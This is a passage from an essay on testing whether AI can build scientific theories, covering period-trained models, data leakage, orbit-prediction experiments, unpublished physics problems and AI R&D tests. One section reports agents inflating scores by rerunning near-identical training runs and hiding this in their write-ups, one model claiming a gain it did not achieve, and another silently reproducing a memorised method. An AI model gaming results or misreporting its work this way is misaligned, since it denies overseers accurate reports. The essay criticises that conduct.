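Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 would be far cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge with only a causal link to the question. Asked about the puzzles of 1911, a modern model could avoid the word "relativity" and still focus on Mercury's orbit because it learned in training that general relativity later explained an anomaly in that orbit.

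Disguising the problem doesn't work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to pick out the reinterpretation in each of five pairs of rival explanations. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but when every name and symbol was replaced, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give.

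The model got relativity right in all 12 disguised trials but averaged about 35% on the other four pairs. It succeeded on relativity because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. Relativity is the discovery people most want to use for this test, but it is also the hardest to hide from a modern model.

### Building a model that stops in 1911

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. The developer has to choose a cutoff date, collect and clean the texts, train the model, teach it to answer questions without using modern material, give it the evidence available at the time, and grade its answers.

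The cutoff determines how much of the discovery the model still has to make. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He soon published the principle that follows from this, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he published a paper arguing that gravity bends light. A model trained on text through 1911 could read both, but it would still have to find that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the equations. With a cutoff at the end of 1913, it could also read the draft theory that Einstein wrote with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, which came very close to the final one. A cutoff of 1906 would exclude all of this work and make the test much harder.

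A newly trained language model only continues text, so it has to be taught to answer questions. Developers normally do this by training it on example conversations, but modern examples would bring in modern ideas and habits.

A grader can use exact figures from physics to check whether a model has rediscovered general relativity. Einstein's 1911 paper implies that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 2GM/(c²R), or about 0.87 arcseconds, where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. The finished theory gives 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds. A grader can therefore tell a model that has the full theory from one that has only absorbed the 1911 paper. Partial credit is harder to judge. The 1913 draft of the theory had the wrong equations, so a grader who accepted only the right ones would have failed it, even though Einstein found them two years later.

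### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to come up with quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. Zhang describes the results, drawing on a Nature feature by the science writer Philip Ball. Hla's prompts described physical phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity he also supplied the lift thought experiment, in which a person in a sealed, accelerating box can't tell acceleration from gravity.

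The model did best on the photoelectric effect, where it suggested that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses. This was close to Einstein's 1905 explanation that light delivers its energy in separate packets, but the model did not develop the idea. Einstein added that a packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why bluer light gives the electrons more energy while brighter light only frees more of them. Without that relationship, the idea of separate pulses predicts very little. The suggestion may not have been a step towards Einstein's theory, since nineteenth-century books discuss at length Isaac Newton's view that light is made of particles.

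The model usually failed outright. It wrote plausibly about physics, but according to Zhang it was imitating the old texts more than grasping how the phenomena were connected.

Hla's task was harder than Einstein's because Einstein could build on the quantum of energy, which Max Planck introduced in December 1900, and the model could not. But it was easier in another way. Philipp Lenard did not publish the crucial measurements of the photoelectric effect until 1902, so anyone who tests a pre-1900 model on it has to put the findings in the prompt. If the prompt reports only the findings that turned out to matter, the model doesn't have to work out which ones those are, as a physicist would.

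The lift was a much bigger hint. Einstein's insight was to think of a falling observer and see that the case mattered. Hla gave the model that insight, and it still did not reach general relativity. The result doesn't show that the model lacked Einstein's imagination, because it failed at the work that follows the insight.

### Talkie-1930

The largest of these models in the spring of 2026 was Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to then. They want to find out whether such models can anticipate later inventions, such as those in the helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper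 on computable numbers.

They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on web text. Comparing the two shows how much of a period model's weakness comes from its training text. Talkie did about as well as its twin on core language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the overall gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect that poor transcription and the subject matter of old books explain much of the rest.

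Levine and colleagues began teaching Talkie to converse with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this makes its behaviour less authentic, and an earlier, smaller version of Talkie spoke in listicles after the process.

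Leaks of later information were a more serious problem. The researchers built a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but the smaller Talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contained some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

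One of their tests was much less exposed to leaks. They showed Talkie a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. Writing such programs is much simpler than building a theory, but it is fairly good evidence that the model could work out something that wasn't in its training text.

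### Where the leaks come from

Levine and colleagues say leakage commonly comes from modern documents with the wrong date and from old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found another source. They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1913 or earlier, but the model contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to periodicals. A library may catalogue a journal under the year it began, so volumes from the 1960s can have a Victorian date.

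Searching for modern words helps identify later documents, but it is hard to decide which words are modern. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes an audit of Polish texts from before 1918. The auditors kept "Hitler" and "Gestapo" on their list of modern words, but "Stalin" was unreliable because they found it as a surname in the press of 1914. The name that communist Poland later took had also appeared in political agitation of 1905–07. Physics has the same difficulty. Writers used the word "relativity" long before Einstein, so a filter that removed texts containing it would also remove some of what he read.

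Developers can also look for leaks in the finished model by measuring how well it predicts descriptions of events from different years. Talkie's predictions get worse after 1930, as expected if no later text leaked into its training data. This pattern doesn't rule out leaks, however, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model, reports similar declines in models whose training text did not stop at 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the chronicle used in the test.

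Luo and colleagues therefore also asked several models directly about events before and after their cutoffs. The table shows the share of events each model described correctly, under the looser of two marking schemes. The last column gives each untuned model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | School science |
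|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis (listed as GPT-1900) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

The low leak rates may understate how much later material leaked in, because a model that recalls little can't reveal much of it. Machina Mirabilis described two or three later events and Talkie about nine. As a share of what each could recall from its own period, those counts are 1.5% and 1.7%, so the two models may be about equally leaky. This also suggests that leaks will show up more as period models improve. None of these figures measures leaks about physics, which are the ones that matter for the Einstein test.

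### What a pass would show

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the ability to build a theory like general relativity. If it has the ability, it passes the test 60% of the time. If it doesn't, it still passes 20% of the time because of leaks. After a pass, the probability that it has the ability is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

Even after the model passes the Einstein test, the odds are three to one that it lacks the ability. If the developers cut the chance of passing because of leaked data to 2%, the same pass raises the probability that the model has the ability to 0.06 / 0.078, or 77%. The model and its answer are the same in both cases, so cleaning the data can change this probability more than anything in the answer.

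Running more tests on a leaky model has limited value. Three passes in a row, each with a 20% chance of coming from leaks, would raise the probability to 75% if the leaks were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because one misdated physics textbook could reveal both quantum mechanics and relativity. A 100,000-word book would make up only about two millionths of TypewriterLM's training text, and a model might not learn much from a single copy, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

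A developer who claims that a model passed should therefore publish the training data, or at least let outsiders search it. It would also help to ask the model about later discoveries that aren't needed to derive general relativity, such as the neutron or the expansion of the universe. If the model can describe either, it may have learned general relativity from its training data too.

### What a failure would show

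A period model's failure to repeat a discovery is weak evidence about today's best models, because period models are small and trained on little text. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as were used for Talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which nobody expected to find general relativity even with the help of the internet.

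Poor text quality makes the shortage worse. Software that transcribes scans of old pages makes many errors. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance that the same computation would give with human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, so text with fewer errors may contain more leaks.

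The school science scores help explain the failures. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and Machina Mirabilis scored 23.9%. The modern wording of the questions may have lowered its score, but a model that does no better than chance on them was unlikely to find general relativity. If such a model had a 1% chance of passing even when a frontier model trained on the same texts would have the ability, its failure should lower the researcher's 10% estimate only to 9.9%.

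These models' training data is also poorly suited to the test. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, while nearly 98% is books from Harvard's library. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English, but Einstein published his 1907 and 1911 papers in German. An English model with a 1911 cutoff would probably have to rediscover the principle, which could already be in a German model's training data.

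Period models also lack the training in reasoning that led to the proofs of 2026. Developers could give a period model reinforcement learning on math problems that a program generates and checks, without using any modern prose. Nobody seems to have published an attempt. Until someone does, a period model's failure to repeat a discovery may show only that it never learned to work on a problem for long.

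### Whether general relativity needed a jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail and thinks more text would not fix the problem. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) begins with a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter. In the diagram, a line jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, from which the scientist deduces consequences to check against experience.

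Zahavy thinks machines are good at induction, which finds general patterns in many examples, and deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. He thinks neither could have supplied the axioms of general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and there was almost none. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, as Newton assumed. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have supplied the axioms because it has to start from them.

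That leaves abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that Einstein did this by imagining how it would feel to fall, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of doing the same because they have only words. He proposes giving AI simulated worlds where it could cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

The obvious reply is that the ideas were already circulating, and Zahavy's own history gives this a good deal of support. Ernst Mach had questioned whether unaccelerated observers deserve special status. Henri Poincaré had the equation for time as measured by a moving observer, though he treated the result as fictitious. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gave Einstein a model for a field theory of gravity. Grossmann found the right mathematics of curvature in existing work, and David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the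 final equations in November 1915.

This reply works better for some parts of the story than for others. Hilbert's race shows that someone else could finish the theory, but he was working from Einstein's ideas, so it doesn't show that anyone else would have had them. Poincaré's case arguably helps Zahavy, because Poincaré had the equation and did not conclude that time itself differs between observers. Huxiu and *The Industrialization of Research* make a similar objection, that special relativity required abandoning the old concepts and that language models only recombine them. The experiment with disguised explanations offers slight support for this objection, since the model couldn't pick out the reinterpretation once the names were gone, but the experiment used a small model and 12 trials per pair.

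Zahavy's argument from scarce data is weaker than it first appears, because scientists can also look for contradictions between theories. Maxwell's equations give light a fixed speed, while Newton's mechanics implies that its speed depends on the observer. Zahavy grants that an AI could notice this clash, much as it notices a bug in code, but doubts that it could choose the axioms that resolve it. But a system could propose thousands of axioms, derive their consequences and discard those that conflict with known facts. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass would rule out a great many. Experiments would have to show whether too many would remain to pick out the right answer, and Zahavy's paper contains none that address this.

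His claim about sensation is also open to doubt. Einstein had never floated in a sealed box in deep space, so he extrapolated from ordinary experiences of falling and being pushed, which people have described in print many times. Researchers could test whether such descriptions are enough by comparing a period model that has access to a physics simulator with a copy that has only text.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that the deepest advances in physics often begin with sparse or misunderstood data. Their list of AI discoveries includes new predictions and new equations, but has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks, the category where they place general relativity. However, they treat the ability to find the right questions and principles as something developers could build.

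Hassabis's test can't settle this dispute because its 1911 cutoff is too late. Zahavy's main example of a jump is Einstein's 1907 idea, which was in print by then. Zahavy also accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. A model that passed with a 1911 cutoff might have read the most important of those assumptions, so Zahavy could consistently say that it hadn't jumped. To test his claim, a developer would need a 1906 cutoff and a prompt that doesn't mention the lift thought experiment.

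### Hints and hindsight

Even a prompt that doesn't mention lifts can give the model a lot of help. "Find a better theory of gravity" implies that Newton's theory needs replacing, which few physicists believed in 1911. Einstein had to choose the problem himself and then keep working on it for eight years. A more demanding test would be to give the model the physics journals of the time and ask it which problems most deserve attention.

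The choice of test cases has a similar bias. Researchers tend to pick famous scientific revolutions, so a model that always recommends overthrowing the accepted theory would do well. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by predicting an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, by predicting a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist. Newton's theory could account for Uranus's orbit but had to be replaced to explain Mercury's. A good set of tests would include both kinds of problem and check whether the model can tell them apart.

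Graders who know the right answer can also read it into answers that don't contain it. Suppose each answer to the photoelectric question has a 1% chance of containing a phrase that sounds like light quanta. If a researcher generates 200 answers, the chance that at least one contains such a phrase is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To guard against this, researchers could limit the number of attempts and make the model choose which answer to submit. They could also mix its answers with wrong theories that physicists proposed at the time, and ask graders which ones deserve further work.

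Independent historians and physicists should choose the discovery and not tell the developers which one it is until the model is finished. They could also let the model request the result of any experiment that scientists of the time could have done. The model would then have to work out which measurements it needed, instead of being given them in the prompt.

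## Testing theory building with simulated worlds and unpublished research

Developers can't easily keep relativity out of a model's training data, because people have been writing about it for more than a century. Tests can avoid most of this leakage by using a world that a researcher has just invented or an answer that a physicist hasn't published, though they get harder to grade as they come closer to real science.

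### A model that predicts planets

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict how planets move also finds the law behind their motion, as people did between Kepler and Newton. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the four researchers, later saw conceptual progress in the unit distance disproof.

Researchers simulated millions of solar systems with Newton's equations and recorded each one as a list of positions, either a week or six months apart. They then trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

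Next they tested whether the model could predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system, then trained it a little further to predict the rest. Someone who knew Newton's law would hardly have needed the examples, but the model's predictions were poor.

To find out what law the model was following, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best matches a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers tried five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas, all wrong. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five did not contain the distance. When the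 researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one general law. They found something similar in the board game Othello, where models trained on lists of moves usually proposed legal moves. But when the researchers trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, and its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

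The model may have been less odd than the five strange formulas make it look. A formula search always returns a formula, even for noise, so the model may not have been following any law.

The comparison also seems unfair because the force depends on the planet's mass, which only the comparison model received. That mass cancels out of the planet's orbit, as it did in the derivation of Kepler's law, so the transformer could learn almost nothing about it from a list of positions and had little chance of finding the complete law. But if the transformer had learned how gravity works and only had to guess the mass, its predicted forces would still have weakened with the square of the distance, and they did not.

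### From ellipses to forces

That paper came out in July 2025. The next February, a different group, based at Stanford University, published a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026). They traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had recorded positions, dividing each axis into 7,000 bins and giving every bin its own code, with nothing to indicate that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The model had to learn the arrangement of the bins from examples, and it learned it only approximately.

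The bins were also coarse. The grid was 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each bin covered about 1.4% of that distance. If you draw a straight line through two consecutive weekly positions of the Earth and extend it for another week, the Sun's pull will put the Earth only about one bin away from the end of the line.

Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new model predicted orbits well. They could read the dimensions of each ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. They call this a Keplerian model. To get a Newtonian model, which represents the force accurately, they had to limit the input to the last two positions instead of the last hundred.

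This restriction gave the model part of the answer. Newton's equation requires only a planet's present position and velocity, which can be calculated from two successive positions, but a researcher who didn't know the law wouldn't know that two were enough. Liu and colleagues defend the restriction as a very general assumption that the future depends on the present and not on a long history, and much of physics works this way.

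It is also less surprising than it sounds that they found the force inside the model. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

So a model that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has more or less calculated the acceleration, and therefore the force per unit of mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model never produces an equation, and that their method only finds quantities the researcher already knows to look for.

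The Keplerian model predicted more accurately because it could average out noise over a hundred positions. A tester who chose between the models on accuracy alone would have picked the one without the force.

This experiment would not be a fair test of a leading language model, because its training data includes many texts about Newton. A tester could instead invent a universe where gravity weakens with distance raised to the power of 2.6, let the model do experiments in it, and ask for the law. This test closely resembles the ESPAI task of finding the equations of a virtual world, which the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to be able to do around 2035.

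### Scoring theories in bits

Description length is a way to compare theories that doesn't reward accuracy alone. Jorma Rissanen introduced the idea in 1978. Imagine sending a colleague a table of measurements in as few bits (ones and zeros) as possible. You could send a theory that roughly reproduces the table, followed by corrections for everything it gets wrong. The theory's score is the total, and lower is better:

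description length = bits to state the theory + bits to state its errors

Suppose theory A takes 50 bits to state and its errors take 3 bits per observation to encode. Theory B takes 400 bits to state, but its errors take only 2 bits per observation.

| Observations | Theory A | Theory B | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 420 | A |
| 100 | 350 | 600 | A |
| 350 | 1,100 | 1,100 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 3,050 | 2,400 | B |

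B fits better in every row. Under the usual way of encoding errors, saving one bit per observation means B's typical error is half as large as A's. But stating B takes 350 extra bits, which the savings offset only after 350 observations.

Fit alone isn't enough to choose a theory when data are few, because a complicated enough theory can fit anything. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points, even random ones, and still be useless for predicting the eleventh. Description length penalizes the curve for those ten numbers. As observations accumulate, the length of the theory matters less, and a better fit is less likely to be luck.

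The method also favours theories that explain many phenomena. Describing five galaxies with a separate law for each takes five statements, while Newton's law of gravitation covers all five and the tides in one.

However, the number of bits needed to state a theory depends on the language. General relativity takes one line for a reader who knows the mathematics of curved space, and many pages for one who doesn't. Testers should therefore choose the language before they see the theories. The choice hardly matters with enough data, but scientists often have to judge new theories when they have little data.

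Mao and Zou (2026), in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, used description length to grade the findings of their own discovery system. The system searches public data for relations between measurements and had accepted 252 that predicted fresh data well enough. Only 36 of these shortened the description of the data. The eight that shortened it most were all known laws or identities, including the formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

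This was one small company's audit of one system, and its version of the method strongly favours exact laws. The company recorded each measurement to a millionth of its typical spread, which takes about 22 bits, and a relation that explains 90% of the variation saves fewer than two of those bits. The Gutenberg–Richter law, which describes how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones, ranked only thirteenth. A correct theory about something as noisy as living cells would probably score poorly too.

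### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Around May 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Raju and his colleagues then asked other physicists for problems of the same kind and collected 50 of them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result.

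Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some problems came from physicists' research notes, but more often a physicist altered a calculation from a recent paper. One problem is to work out when information starts to come out of a certain kind of black hole in four dimensions. Raju and others had published the answer for five dimensions, and Raju took about a day to adapt the calculation.

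At a talk in September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. Soon afterwards, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the full set. The researchers showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. It answered that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The physicists checked their solutions, found subtle errors, and raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50. The remaining problem was something of a trick question. Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average.

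| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent attempted the problem set only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little. Some physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leakage. But leakage is unlikely to explain answers that were right where the answer key was wrong.

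Other benchmarks had made AI look much weaker at physics. The best score on CritPt, another set of research-level problems, was 30.6% in May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026). Chandra and colleagues think their problems are more advanced on average, and note that some older benchmarks may mark answers inaccurately. Inaccurate marking is plausible, given the errors in their own answer key, but the models also improved a great deal between May and October.

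### What physicists think is left for them

Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second version. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he said. Many open problems remain, but nobody has the answers needed to grade attempts at them.

A well-defined calculation comes late in a theoretical physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues describe the earlier stages as constructing a theory, asking the right questions of it, and turning those questions into calculations. Their test is like giving a system Einstein's equations and asking it to calculate Mercury's orbit, which takes skill but doesn't require the system to find the equations.

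Chandra and colleagues think current agents are worse at the earlier stages. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is just as interesting, but in their experience agents don't do this well. Agents asked to propose new problems focus too much on details that a person might find dull. They say they can't quantify these impressions, and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

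The way two physicists describe using AI fits this account, since neither mentions getting a theory from it. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, uses it for calculations and literature searches. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the wrong answers in Raju's set, now has Astra check one of his old papers each day, and it nearly always finds something to comment on. (OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free.)

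Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. If calculation were the main obstacle to new theories, agents that calculate this well should soon produce new theories. But in October, Astra had been out for less than two months, so the lack of breakthroughs was not yet strong evidence that something else is missing.

### Inventing a training method

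*FrontierPhysics* (2026) is meant to test more of the research process, with tasks that physicists designed from their own projects in theory, computation and experiment. But whole projects are easier to test in AI research, where most experiments run on a computer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a method for training language models that would beat a strong existing one. Each model received 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and had no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

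Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignores how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, despite the model's claim that it did.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high.

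Published successes are a demanding standard because the many ideas that failed never became papers. Most human researchers given the same task and resources would probably also have fallen well short.

The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included information about the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. This also shows that such a test can expire within months, once newer models are trained on data that includes the answer.

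### Repeating a study before it is published

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to maximise. They took the questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing time to write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. One got a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

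Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators forecast the outcome, and their median was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and did all the other engineering the research required.

They were much worse at deciding what to do. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and left more than half of their usage budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, although they needed a different approach.

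The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a tiny sample. But both reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The agents that failed in these two studies are already out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Scores on Raju's problems rose from 60% to 98% within weeks. Judgment may improve more slowly because it is much harder to mark and therefore to train, but it would still be worth checking whether anyone has repeated these two studies before citing them in 2027.

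### Recognising a breakthrough early

Researchers can test one part of scientific judgment separately by asking a model which new ideas will turn out to matter. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark for this. They are concerned that a model that confidently predicts a paper's future impact may only be responding to the authors' prestige or the topic's popularity.

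A fair test would use papers published after the model's training data ends and hide the authors' names. It would also compare the model's choices with those of a simple rule, such as always picking the most fashionable topic.

The main difficulty in testing whether a model can predict which new ideas will last is that the answer can take decades to emerge. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. An answer key based on thirty years of citations would have marked his paper as unimportant. We could test models trained only on historical text without waiting, because we already know which ideas of their time lasted. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could come up with such ideas itself.

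### Checking a claimed new theory

When someone announces that an AI has built a new theory, there will be no hidden answer to compare it with. Judges can begin by searching for earlier versions of the idea, which takes little effort and may show that the theory isn't new. Web search made little difference to the scores on Raju's problems, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. In Epoch AI's test, both write-ups barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had built on. A system can express an old idea in new notation, so searching for the theory's terminology isn't enough. It would be better to show the equations and predictions to specialists in several neighbouring fields and ask whether they have seen them before.

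Judges also need a record of human help. Kirgis and colleagues documented three interventions: they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. Readers can use this list to decide how independent the agents were. For a new theory, the record should also include who chose the problem, what hints the prompts contained, and how many attempts people discarded.

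Developers have the most reason to leave out failed attempts. Anthropic's *vibe physics* similarly criticizes several systems for automated science, whose successes can come from running hundreds or thousands of trials and calling the best one interesting. Peer review doesn't solve this problem. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer who submits twenty weak papers, each with a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, can expect two acceptances and doesn't have to report the rejections.

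A new theory should also make new predictions, especially where its rivals predict something else. Kepler's laws and Newton's theory agree closely about a lone planet orbiting a star. If a second star passes nearby, Newton's theory gives the planet's new path, while Kepler's laws don't cover the case. Developers should publish such predictions, with numbers, before anyone has the data. Mao and Zou did this on a small scale by registering two predictions about how their system's future findings would score.

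People with no stake in the system should then run the experiments, ideally in more than one laboratory. They should decide in advance how many runs to do and report all of them, which would prevent the kind of selective reporting seen in Epoch AI's test. Checking a prediction might take weeks for a new alloy or decades for dark matter. Until the results are in, it would be more accurate to call the idea a candidate theory.

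Finally, judges can test whether anyone understands the theory. They could give a written explanation to physicists who had no part in the work and ask them to predict the results of new experiments without the AI system. If the physicists succeed, the explanation contains what they need, but if they fail, the AI may still be making accurate predictions that nobody can explain.

### Whether an accurate model that nobody understands is a theory

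The orbit experiments give one reason to say no. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, but very little of what it had learned carried over to forces. Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary for scientific understanding but not sufficient, since a system that only fits curves can't be relied on in situations unlike its training data. Its users may not be able to tell in advance which situations those are. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also unintelligible so far, but a computer has checked every step, whereas an opaque model of nature may fail in cases nobody has tested. Scientists also correct theories, combine them and extend them to new subjects, which is very hard to do with principles that nobody can state.

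However, whether people understand a theory depends partly on the people. Few physicists could follow general relativity in 1915, but it was already a theory. Quantum mechanics is among physicists' best theories, though they still disagree about what it means. Some parts of nature may also be too complicated for a short explanation. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without giving a simple rule for how they fold, and there may be no such rule to find. A model can also contain a principle that nobody has extracted yet, as Liu and colleagues' model contained the force without outputting an equation.

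Researchers can settle part of this disagreement without understanding how the model works. They can use Vafa and colleagues' method, which is to give the model a few examples of a related quantity and check whether it predicts the rest correctly. If a model of planetary motion passed this test for forces, energies, tides and passing stars, it would contain something that can do much of what a theory does.

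Such a model still wouldn't explain anything to anyone, and explaining is part of what a scientific theory is for. It would be better described as strong evidence that there is a theory to find and a very good tool for finding it. Kepler's laws were useful to Newton in the same way.

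## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

Researchers can score a forecast only if the forecaster gave a numerical probability and people can tell whether the event happened, as Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. Giving a number is easy, so most of the work goes into defining the event. Before asking anyone, the question writer has to choose an achievement, decide what evidence would show it, name a judge and set dates. Afterwards, someone has to combine the answers and, perhaps years later, settle the question.

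### Choosing the achievement and the evidence

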